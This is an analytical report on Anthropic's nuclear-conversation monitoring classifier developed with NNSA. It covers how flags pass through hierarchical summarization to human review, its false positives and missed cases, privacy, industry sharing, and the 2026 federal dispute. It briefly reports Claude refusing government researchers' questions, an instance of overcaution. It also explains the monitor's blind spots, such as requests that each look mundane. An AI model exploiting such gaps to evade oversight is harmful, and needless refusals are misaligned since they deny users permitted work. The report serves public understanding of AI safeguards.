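A blocking classifier acts during a conversation. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a customer has built Claude into its own product, the reply stops partway and the customer's software receives a code that marks a refusal. A monitoring classifier only records a label, so the user notices nothing unless Anthropic later acts on the account.

Anthropic described the nuclear classifier only as a way to monitor conversations, but several outlets described it as a way to block them. Semafor reported that the tool could block conversations, and Exchange Monitor reported that Anthropic was developing a way to block concerning nuclear conversations. TechRadar's *Anthropic will nuke your attempt to use AI to build a nuke* called the classifier a "narrowly tailored filter" against people trying to build a bomb at home. FedScoop came closer to Anthropic's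 description, calling it a tool that detects and flags conversations.

Anthropic's own wording encouraged the mistaken belief that the classifier blocks conversations. The company compared it to a spam filter, which keeps junk out of an inbox. It also explained the value of accuracy by pointing out that an overcautious AI system might refuse to help with legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, but a classifier that only monitors conversations cannot refuse requests.

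Anthropic uses other classifiers to block some nuclear requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, came with Constitutional Classifiers, which block a narrow category of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*. A conversation with Sonnet 4.5 about a weapon could therefore be blocked and also fall within the monitored share. Anthropic has not said whether NNSA's list contributed to the blocking rules. It would have a reason to keep the two separate, because users learn they have reached a limit when they are blocked, but not when they are silently flagged.

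### From a flag to a decision about an account

Anthropic's nuclear post mentions one step after a conversation is flagged, hierarchical summarization, in which a language model summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes in more detail how Anthropic's Safeguards staff used the method. It covers computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing, so applying the later steps below to nuclear conversations is partly an inference.

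| Step | What happens | Has Anthropic confirmed it for nuclear conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The classifier labels a conversation concerning | Yes |
| Summaries | A model summarises flagged conversations together | Yes |
| Human review | Staff read the summary and some of the original text | Only by implication: it wrote that "we ultimately determined" some flags were benign |
| Action | Anthropic warns or bans the user | No |

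Sumers and colleagues developed the method because ordinary classifiers reduce each exchange to a number, which hides conduct that is harmful only when repeated many times. In their example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single request looks the same in both cases.

The model first summarizes each exchange, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted, any real-world effect, and details such as the language used. A model can read hundreds of these summaries at once. At 300 tokens each, 300 summaries total 90,000 tokens, less than one very long exchange.

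The model then reads the summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks down what the user was using Claude for, analyses possible harms and cites representative exchanges. The model also assigns one of several harm tiers, which its instructions define with examples. The tier helps determine whether a person should review the report.

If a reviewer agrees that the report indicates a likely violation, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's other exchanges. The random sample presumably helps the reviewer catch a report that overstates the significance of a few unusual requests. If the reviewer confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn the user or ban the account.

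A reporter might have 40 conversations with Claude in a week. In one, she asks what inspectors look for at a damaged nuclear plant, and the classifier flags it. In the others, she edits articles, checks dates and drafts interview questions. A model given only the flagged conversation might not be able to tell whether her question was harmless, but summaries of all 40 would show that she was working as a journalist.

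Anthropic's staff checked the method by comparing summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for a decision about harm. These figures are for computer use and include summaries rated "mostly" accurate or complete. Sumers and colleagues called the reports on users' overall patterns highly reliable but gave no figure.

The figures may not carry over to nuclear conversations. A short summary could leave out the technical detail that made an exchange dangerous, and a rater without nuclear training might not notice the omission. NNSA could not easily help, because its staff did not see users' conversations.

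The summarizing model is also instructed to flag plainly harmful behaviour that the written rules don't describe, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives that the rules did not explicitly cover. In principle this could make up for gaps in NNSA's list of subjects that Anthropic cannot find by itself. But the model would have to read conversations the classifier had passed as benign, and Anthropic described the nuclear step as a review of flagged conversations, which can correct wrong flags but cannot find harmful conversations the classifier missed.

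Sumers and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was already extending the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to help specialists review patterns of use and refine their ideas of who might do harm and how. By that August, Anthropic was applying the method to conversations from the nuclear classifier.

### False flags during events in the Middle East

Anthropic has published two findings from live use. One is that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew public attention to nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, hierarchical summarization then correctly identified these conversations as harmless, because reviewing several flagged conversations together gave it more context.

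The episode suggests that false positives cluster in time. A war prompts many people to ask Claude similar questions within the same few days, and some of those questions will use words and technical details that are rare in ordinary conversations. If Anthropic measured the false positive rate in a quiet month, it would underestimate the number of wrong flags in a week like that one.

It is unclear whether the summarization step combined conversations from one user or from many. The computer-use system usually grouped one person's exchanges. If the nuclear system did the same, the extra context was that person's other questions, and someone who opened an account to ask a single question about the strikes would have had none. If Anthropic instead grouped flagged conversations from many users, the model's input would have included many people's questions about the same event. That would also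 show that a newcomer's question was harmless, but a real attempt at misuse in the same week could more easily be mistaken for interest in the news. Citations to individual exchanges, which the computer-use reports include, would reduce that risk if somebody checked them.

Anthropic did not say how many conversations the classifier flagged wrongly, what share of all flags these made up, or whether it changed the classifier afterwards. It also did not say how it knew that the summarization step was right, though its staff had presumably read at least some of the conversations. It chose an example in which summarization worked, and reported nothing about wrong flags that summarization failed to clear. Those would be more serious, since a person would probably have to read the conversations.

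### Test queries from Anthropic's own red team

Anthropic also reports that the classifier correctly identified queries from some of its red teamers as potentially harmful. The red teamers were doing routine testing with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know the classifier was running.

In one respect this is better evidence than the 96% figure, because the red teamers, unlike the staff who generated the synthetic prompts, were not trying to test the classifier and so could not have shaped their prompts to suit it. The catch also shows that the whole process worked on live traffic, from reading a conversation to getting a flag to someone who could explain it.

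Anthropic did not say how many queries the red teamers sent or how many the classifier missed. The red teamers' prompts were deliberately concerning, which probably made them easier to recognise than prompts from someone trying to hide their purpose. Anthropic is also more likely to learn of queries the classifier caught than of those it missed, because a missed query gives staff nothing to notice.

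Anthropic could correct that bias here, because it knows who its red teamers are. If they kept records of their prompts, the company could count how many fell within the monitored share and how many of those the classifier flagged. If it flagged 47 of 50, for example, that would give an estimate, from a small sample, of the detection rate on prompts written without the classifier in mind.

Similarly, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues found in computer use, apart from that of known red teamers, was a limited amount of advertising spam. Anthropic gave its nuclear red-team case as an example of the classifier's true positives, so there may have been more, but it has not reported a confirmed attempt by an outsider.

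### Nuclear safeguards in later Claude models

Anthropic does not appear to have published anything more about the classifier's performance since August 2025. System cards are unlikely to include this information, because each card mostly describes one model and the classifier works outside the model.

The most likely place for an extension was the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but comes with extra classifiers so that the public can use it. Anthropic wrote in the system card that they respond to four subjects:

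- cybersecurity
- biology and chemistry
- attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers
- work that would speed up the development of frontier AI

These classifiers do not cover nuclear topics. In Claude's apps, a request that triggers one of them goes to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release), and the user gets a notice. The developer API blocks such requests by default and returns a reason.

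spokes-wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), an unofficial copy of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists refusal categories for cybersecurity, biology, competing-model development and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. It is a weak source, but it agrees with the card in having no nuclear category.

In its launch post, Anthropic justified the new classifiers by writing that models of this class had frontier abilities in cybersecurity and research biology that could substantially help malicious users. That reason does not obviously extend to nuclear weapons. Anthropic may not have seen a similar jump in the models' nuclear abilities, or it may have left that judgement to NNSA.

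Fable 5 probably still has some nuclear blocking from its older safeguards. The card describes the standard blocking classifiers as protection against "harmful chemical/biological use", while the description on the Sonnet 4.5 help page also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic may have narrowed the classifiers, but the card's wording seems more likely to be shorthand, because the rules for the redesigned classifier that Anthropic researchers described in January 2026 covered all four kinds of weapon.

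The card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026, continues the pattern. Its section on catastrophic risks covers chemical and biological weapons and AI systems that act on their own, and its contents list has no nuclear heading.

Later that month Anthropic disclosed another set of classifiers, which detect and block requests about "high-yield explosives and weapons development". These are probably not an extension of the NNSA project. Anthropic used the phrase while discussing conventional arms, though it could cover a nuclear weapon. "High-yield explosives" is also the usual American term for the E in CBRNE, which lists nuclear weapons separately.

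### Enforcement staff and the 2026 misuse report

A job advertisement is better evidence that Anthropic kept monitoring nuclear conversations. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026), posted on a jobs site on 12 July 2026, offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year. According to another copy of the listing, Anthropic wanted someone to investigate users' interactions with its models and "own" the monitoring workflows for radiological and nuclear harm. Applicants needed a nuclear-related degree or experience, as well as a background in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse of online services. The job included on-call duty.

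The listing suggests that Anthropic had nuclear monitoring workflows in some form by mid-2026, or was about to set them up. Its public parts don't mention the classifier or NNSA. The listing also covers radiological harm, which Anthropic's account of the classifier left out.

No nuclear specialists were listed on Anthropic's Safeguards team in August 2025, so whoever reviewed the classifier's first flags may have had to judge unfamiliar technical material. The company had already advertised for technical staff in the field in a 2025 listing, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, for a team that builds safety systems. A specialist would fill the gap, but an analyst from a weapons laboratory might not be free to explain to colleagues what was wrong with a dangerous answer.

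Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent misuse, in areas from explosives to financial scams. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that keeping models from giving out potentially harmful information was "central to responsible development". Hiring on this scale shows that the company expected work in all these areas, but not that anyone had found a nuclear case.

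Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. None of the six weapons cases concerns a nuclear device. The closest case, which Anthropic classed as conventional, is a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, including a planned ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 km.

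The report includes no nuclear case, which is mild evidence that Anthropic did not find a serious one. The company chose its most notable and novel cases, and a credible attempt to build a nuclear weapon with Claude would surely qualify. But Anthropic might have kept such a case secret at the government's request, and the report does not cover the classifier's first months.

When Anthropic confirmed misuse in the weapons cases, it banned the accounts it could link to the people involved, shared information with governments and other companies where it thought this appropriate, and used what it had learned to improve its safeguards. In one case, a user in Russia had Claude help him buy goods with both civilian and military uses, and Anthropic wrote that each of his requests looked mundane by itself. Nuclear programmes also depend on buying such goods. A classifier that looks for weapons physics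 in one conversation could easily miss this kind of activity, but a summary of everything a user had asked might reveal it.

### Engineers, students and journalists

No nuclear engineer, student or journalist appears to have complained publicly about the classifier. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of how often it flags their conversations, because users see no sign when a monitor wrongly flags a conversation.

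Most of what Anthropic has said about the burden on users concerns classifiers that block. Besides the warning on its Sonnet 4.5 help page, Anthropic wrote in the Fable 5 launch post that it had deliberately made the new safeguards cautious, so harmless requests would sometimes trigger them and frustrate some users. By September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards had fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but still blocked some benign work.

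Blocking classifiers improve partly because customers notice their mistakes. Anthropic has less outside pressure to correct a silent monitor, which could keep flagging conversations wrongly for a long time if Anthropic's own reviewers didn't look for errors.

False flags probably fall unevenly across users. Reactor engineers and physicists ask technical questions every day, so even a small error rate would eventually flag many of them. Summarization should help them, because a long record of ordinary professional work is good evidence that the questions are part of their job. It would help less for a student who had used Claude only for one essay on the Manhattan Project. Journalists and arms-control researchers are most likely to be wrongly flagged when nuclear weapons are in the news, which is also when reviewers have the most flags to deal with.

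The more serious harm would be a wrong warning or ban, and Anthropic has not said whether any nuclear flag has led to one. Anthropic wrote that it considers both the likelihood and the scale of misuse when it develops enforcement procedures. Nuclear misuse would do enormous harm, but the chance that any particular user intends it is tiny. A company that gave most weight to scale might ban people on thin evidence. Anthropic's account of the classifier doesn't mention a way to appeal.

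### Privacy

The monitor works only if software also reads the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Email providers scan for spam in much the same way, and a label that no person sees does little harm. Sumers and colleagues wrote that summaries have the same access restrictions as the original text, and that only the Safeguards team uses hierarchical summarization. They gave privacy as one reason for not having staff read conversations that no classifier has flagged.

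The comparison with email is weaker in other ways. The criteria for a nuclear flag come from a government agency, and users cannot see them because the list is controlled. A person who writes to Claude about a confidential source, an employer's reactor or a medical treatment may not expect that a classifier's mistake about one question could lead an employee to read the conversation.

Summarization can clear a wrong flag before anyone reads the conversation, which protects the user's privacy. But in the computer-use version, the model reads much more of what that person has written to do this, and a reviewer who is still suspicious then reads a random sample that may be unrelated to the flag. In the earlier example, Anthropic's software would have to read the reporter's 39 other conversations for their context to help her.

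Anthropic has not said whether it would tell NNSA or the police about a confirmed nuclear case. It passed on information about the conventional weapons cases, so it would probably report a nuclear one too. Few people would object to reporting a real case, but reporting a mistaken one could have much worse consequences for the user than a closed account.

Anthropic could let users judge these risks by publishing how many conversations the classifier flagged each year, how many of those the summarization step cleared, how many a person read, and how many accounts the company acted against. None of these numbers would reveal an indicator. Anthropic would also have to publish the percentage of traffic the classifier covers, because low totals would mean little without it.

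## Sharing the method through the Frontier Model Forum

In both of its August 2025 posts, Anthropic wrote that it "will share our approach" with the Frontier Model Forum, in the hope that the partnership could become a "blueprint" for any AI developer to build similar safeguards with NNSA. It promised to share only an "approach", and only with the Forum. Other developers could follow the blueprint only if NNSA agreed to work with each of them.

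In the longer post, Anthropic also wrote that it was "making these resources available" so that other leading AI companies could adopt similar safeguards "if they choose". The main text doesn't list the resources. In return, Anthropic wanted to learn how other companies deal with the same kind of risk. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, which sounds more like finished software than a method.

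Anthropic had made a similar promise to Axios in November 2024 about the NNSA pilot's findings, but there seems to be no public account of it keeping that promise.

### What Anthropic could hand over

Anthropic probably cannot share the list of risk indicators on its own, because NNSA wrote and controls it. Another company would need NNSA's permission to see the list, and so would the Forum's staff if they were to pass it on. This is presumably why Anthropic described the blueprint as something a developer would follow "in partnership with NNSA".

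Anthropic generated the test prompts itself, but based them on NNSA's examples. A few hundred prompts sorted into concerning and benign would show a reader roughly where the boundary lies, so the concerning ones may need the same protection as the list. If several companies ran their classifiers on one shared set, NNSA could compare the results. The set would lose its value as a test once the companies began adjusting their classifiers to it.

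The trained classifier is the part Anthropic is least likely to share. If it is a version of Claude, as seems probable, sharing it would mean giving a competitor a copy of one of Anthropic's commercial models. Anthropic could instead run the classifier as a service, but then the other company would have to send its users' conversations to Anthropic. Training a small separate model for sharing would avoid both problems, though someone would still have to check whether that model revealed anything about the list.

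Anthropic has already published an outline of the method. A second company would learn more from the details Anthropic left out, such as the type of model, the threshold and the number of rounds of testing. The most useful document might be the legal agreement between Anthropic and the NNSA. Anthropic wrote that the hardest part was the gap between a security agency and a private company, so a copy of the agreement could save the next company months of negotiation.

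### The Forum and its rules for sharing

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page, though Axios named them as co-founders. These six companies were still its only members when Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

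The Frontier Model Forum is a small nonprofit. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million the year before. Each member has one seat on the board, and Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, holds the company's seat. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. These criteria exclude most companies that offer chatbots to the public.

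In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement on sharing sensitive information. It is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes how the members' experts and lawyers spent a year defining its scope. Lawyers matter here because the members compete with one another, and competitors who exchange business information can break antitrust law. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

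- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- "capabilities of concern", which include abilities related to nuclear weapons

A finding that a model had given dangerous help with weapons would clearly fit the agreement. A monitoring method fits less clearly, because all three categories describe dangers and a classifier is a defence. The members seem to read the categories broadly, though. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions "enhanced safety protocols" among the things members have exchanged.

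In a March 2025 brief on biological tests, the Forum proposed three tiers of information: what can be public, what should go only to trusted expert networks, and what a company should keep private. Under the same tiers, the outline of the classifier's method would be public, while the threshold, the error rates by subject and the benign prompts could go to the trusted network. The concerning prompts would probably stay with NNSA and Anthropic, and NNSA would decide who may see the list.

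### What has come of the offer

The Forum has not published a nuclear safeguard, a list of indicators or any report saying that Anthropic shared its approach. Its publications page lists eight briefs and reports dated between the announcement and September 2026. Only one is about a nuclear subject, although another, from July 2026, covers testing models in several languages for CBRN and cyber risks.

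The Frontier Model Forum's nuclear publication is its January 2026 research update, which covers the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear sites but not weapons development. The Forum mentioned classifiers in it once, as something that could "flag keywords", and linked to Anthropic's post. It listed them as an option alongside removing certain information from models and limiting what nuclear sites make public. The Forum was unsure which further measures the field needed, or whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry should take them.

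The update also suggests a different direction from Anthropic's. The Forum proposed shared model tests that use no sensitive or classified information, whereas NNSA's list was meant to draw on knowledge outsiders don't have. Companies could share tests built only from open material much more easily, but those tests would cover weapons development less well, which is probably partly why the Forum chose to study sites and materials.

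The classifier may have prompted the Forum to start a nuclear workstream. The Forum's December 2025 annual report lists four workstreams, on biology, cybersecurity, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. By the end of January 2026, when the Forum published its research update, it also had a nuclear workstream with its own web page, so that workstream was probably new. The only item in the page's newsroom was the Axios story about the classifier. The Forum had also been holding its nuclear workshops during 2025, which could also have led to the workstream.

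Anthropic may have shared the method privately. The Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that it aimed to share tools too sensitive to release publicly. But the only joint resources it described were for cyber and biological risks, including documents on how models should respond to dual-use prompts and data for testing them. A comparable nuclear resource would have been obvious to mention, even without details. Anthropic's announcement still describes the sharing as a future plan, though this is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because companies rarely update old announcements. There is no public evidence that another company has received anything beyond what Anthropic published.

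### How other developers treat nuclear risk

No other large developer appears to have announced a nuclear classifier built with NNSA. Other developers also differ on whether to include nuclear weapons in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out which dangers they will test for and how they will respond. This comparison uses the 2025 editions, and companies revise these documents often.

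Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon each put nuclear weapons in a combined CBRN category. As with Anthropic's system cards, readers can learn little from the label about how much nuclear testing was done, because biological tests make up most of the published work across the industry. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but had no nuclear category. xAI wrote about weapons of mass destruction in general and focused its published tests on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

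OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one category. The April 2025 edition still tracks biological and chemical risks but moves nuclear and radiological risks down to a research category, which means OpenAI studies them without applying the same thresholds and safeguards. This choice is defensible if a lack of material, rather than a lack of knowledge, keeps people from building a bomb.

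OpenAI had earlier written, in the December 2024 system card for its o1 model, that it did not use classified information or Restricted Data, and that fully assessing how much the model could help with nuclear weapons would require work with the Department of Energy. Anthropic had run into the same obstacle. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that the national laboratories would use its models for research, including work on nuclear security, but that agreement didn't include a monitor for the public's conversations.

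### What a second company would have to do

A company that wanted to follow the blueprint would first need NNSA to trust it with the list. The list is apparently controlled but not classified, so the company's engineers probably wouldn't need security clearances. But if the handling rules excluded non-US citizens, much of the team might not be allowed to see the list, because large AI companies hire internationally.

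The company would then have to write its own policy. NNSA's indicators describe signs of weapons work, but they don't specify what a company should do about a novelist who wants realistic detail or a professor preparing a lecture. Two companies with the same list could reasonably label the same conversation differently. Each would also have to decide which conversations it may monitor, since AI companies promise some business customers not to store their data.

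A company adopting the method could not rely on Anthropic's test results. A different model would produce different scores, so Anthropic's threshold would not apply. The company's users would also differ. A company that sells a research assistant to power utilities would see many more reactor engineers than one with a general chatbot, and such classifiers are most likely to wrongly flag specialists. The company would need its own harmless conversations to measure false positives, and NNSA's help to measure detection.

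The largest continuing expense is probably reviewing flagged conversations. Suppose a service handles a million nuclear-related conversations a year, nearly all harmless, and its classifier has a false positive rate of 1%. It would flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, and at five minutes each, one person would need about 830 hours to read them, or five months of full-time work. If a summarization step correctly cleared nine out of ten, the reading would take about two weeks. At a false positive rate of 3.5%, which Anthropic's test could not rule out, the reading would take roughly a year and a half without summarization.

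These amounts are trivial for a company the size of Google. They are more of a burden for a small company, particularly because reviewers need some nuclear knowledge, which few people have. The spokesperson's claim that others could easily implement the tool is therefore plausible for the software, which was not the difficult part of the work.

### Models that anyone can download

A company can monitor conversations only if they pass through its computers. Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls or has arrangements with, so the company can run a classifier on users' questions there. Users can't switch the classifier off because it isn't on their machines.

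Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model privately. The publisher doesn't see those conversations or know who is having them, and cannot close anyone's account. It can supply a classifier with the model, as OpenAI did when it released safety models for others to use, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use the classifier. Someone seeking a weapon would have no reason to use it, though honest operators may well do so.

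Publishing a classifier would also raise a secrecy problem. A classifier that used NNSA's indicators would have to contain them in some form, so publishing it would give the whole world a controlled list, or something trained on it.

The publisher's main opportunities come before release. It can test the model for dangerous abilities and decline to publish it if they are serious. It can also remove sensitive material from the training data so the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum called this promising but said its effectiveness is still an open research question. For nuclear weapons, someone would again have to know which documents to remove. A publisher without access to NNSA's knowledge might remove a lot of ordinary physics and miss the sensitive documents.

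Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which keep the models on their own servers and charge for access. These companies can run a classifier just as Anthropic does. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, host models from many developers, so a filter on their hosting services could cover dozens of open-weight models at once. The two companies might hesitate, because their customers are often businesses that pay partly for the assurance that nobody will look at their data. Even if every large host agreed, the classifier wouldn't cover copies that people run privately.

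### CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce

Developers can also reach government experts through CAISI, the Commerce Department's office for testing commercial AI, which signs agreements that let the government evaluate models before release. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, bringing the total to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

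By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, as in NNSA's work with Claude.

CAISI brings in those specialists through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, whose experts from several agencies take part in evaluations and give feedback. The Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories were among the first members when the Commerce Department set up the taskforce in November 2024, so it has access to nuclear expertise. In its announcement, CAISI mentions national security risks in general and does not say how many of the 40 evaluations, if any, dealt with nuclear weapons.

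| Developer | Member of the Forum | CAISI agreement by May 2026 | Nuclear weapons in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Part of a CBRN category; NNSA does the testing |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Research category only |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Part of a CBRN category |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Part of a CBRN category |
| Amazon | Yes | None announced | Part of a CBRN category |
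| Meta | Yes | None announced | No nuclear category |
| xAI | No | Yes | Part of weapons of mass destruction |

A CAISI evaluation tests what a model could do for a user at a particular moment, usually before release. Unlike a classifier, it doesn't cover what people ask for afterwards, and CAISI does not monitor the public's conversations. But the evaluation's findings could inform a classifier. If testers in a classified setting found that a new model was unusually helpful on some subject, NNSA could add that subject to its list without telling the developer exactly what the model had said.

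Anthropic said its work with CAISI and the British AI Security Institute began with consultations and grew into both having regular access to its systems during development. A company with a CAISI agreement would already have a channel to the government and might not need the Forum to introduce it to NNSA. Going through CAISI may be the more realistic route for xAI, which is outside the Forum.

### Would a voluntary standard help?

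The argument for a common standard is that people who want help with a weapon can choose a company that doesn't monitor. Suppose six companies each receive an equal share of these people, and a classifier that reads all of a company's traffic catches 94.8% of them, as in Anthropic's test. It would catch about 16% of the total if one company used it and 79% if five did. But if these people learned which company didn't monitor and all went there, the other five would catch nobody.

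The example is exaggerated, since few people would know which companies monitor conversations, and being pushed towards a weaker model is an obstacle. It still shows why the last few companies to adopt a safeguard matter more than the first few. A standard would also be cheap compared with what these companies spend on developing models, and NNSA would not need to repeat most of the work it did to write the list.

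However, if every company used the same list and NNSA had left out an important subject, they would all miss it, and no company's results would reveal the gap. If two companies used lists written by different experts, one company's classifier might flag a conversation that the other's would pass, and NNSA could learn from the difference. Companies sharing NNSA's list could get some of this benefit by adding their own indicators and reporting to NNSA what those caught.

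A common standard could also make the public too confident. Anthropic's 96% comes from one small synthetic test of one classifier, and an industry announcement could easily repeat the figure as though it applied to every company that had adopted the approach. Heidy Khlaaf's objection, which the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises, would also apply to other companies, since their models presumably have no access to nuclear secrets either. A shared filter would not settle it. Publishing each company's error rates on a test that NNSA controlled would inform the public better than publishing a list of adopters.

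No company has to adopt the approach, since the Forum's agreement is voluntary and Anthropic offered its resources only to companies that want them. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argued that developers need clearer frameworks and legal protections before they will share information responsibly. A company that monitors its users for signs of nuclear weapons work takes on the expense of monitoring, false alarms and awkward questions about privacy. A competitor that doesn't monitor avoids these problems and is unlikely to be blamed unless something goes badly wrong.

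The Forum's membership also limits who would receive the method. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies outside it, but will start with other frontier developers. Small companies that host open-weight models for paying customers would come much later, if at all, although they may have the fewest safeguards. NNSA could reach them by offering the list directly to any American company that runs a model for the public and accepts the handling rules, though each additional holder would make a leak more likely. Foreign developers would probably still be excluded, since an American weapons agency is unlikely to give a controlled list to a company in China. People in the United States could still use Chinese models as easily as anyone else.

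## How the 2026 federal order against Anthropic affected the work

Any company that adopts Anthropic's approach needs NNSA as a partner. In February 2026, Anthropic's own partnership with the agency came into doubt because of a dispute with the Defense Department unrelated to the classifier.

### The dispute and the order

Salem (2026) reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The Pentagon later insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, argued that the law already restricted both uses. Buntz (2026) reports in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that the Pentagon offered to acknowledge these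 legal restrictions in writing, but Anthropic thought the wording left loopholes.

On 27 February President Trump wrote on social media that federal agencies must "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that he gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out and told most other agencies to stop at once. Buntz also limits the six months to military users, but Salem describes them as applying to agencies in general. NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so it probably had no grace period.

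The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a company's products out of military contracts. The Pentagon said on 5 March that it had formally notified the company, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

Salem cites a Washington Post report that the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. NNSA's work with Anthropic instead concerned what members of the public might do with Claude.

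### The Energy Department's review

A week after the order, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". On 17 March the department gave the same answer to The Hill, whose report *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026) found that several agencies had received no formal guidance beyond the president's post. The Department of Health and Human Services had cut off Claude within hours, and staff lost work they had stored in it. The Energy Department was slower, and The Hill wrote that the effect on nuclear weapons research was unclear. The Energy Department does not appear to have published the result of its review.

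The review also covered scientists' everyday use of Claude. FedScoop reported that Anthropic had opened Claude's enterprise version to all Lawrence Livermore staff, as many as 10,000 people, after a pilot there. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* also names Lawrence Berkeley, a DOE laboratory outside NNSA. There seems to be no public report of whether either laboratory switched Claude off.

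The laboratories had a second problem because private contractors run them. Hegseth wrote that no contractor doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, read the restriction more narrowly, as covering only projects that involve a company's military contracts. Even under that reading, it would be hard to tell which projects were covered at a laboratory that designs warheads.

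Read literally, the president's order applied to only part of the nuclear project. NNSA would have to stop testing Claude, because testing requires using it. But NNSA does not use Anthropic's technology to revise its list of indicators or check a table of results, and Anthropic runs the classifier on its own systems. Officials may not have made these distinctions. A federal technology leader told The Hill that some political appointees seemed to be giving staff orders based on social media posts.

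### The courts and the exceptions

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 27 August. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* describes the California case as a challenge to the broader federal restrictions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin granted a permanent injunction.

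On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. The judges relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which they read as not requiring hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A refusal that protects the public can therefore count against a supplier when the user is the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems with refusals.

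Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

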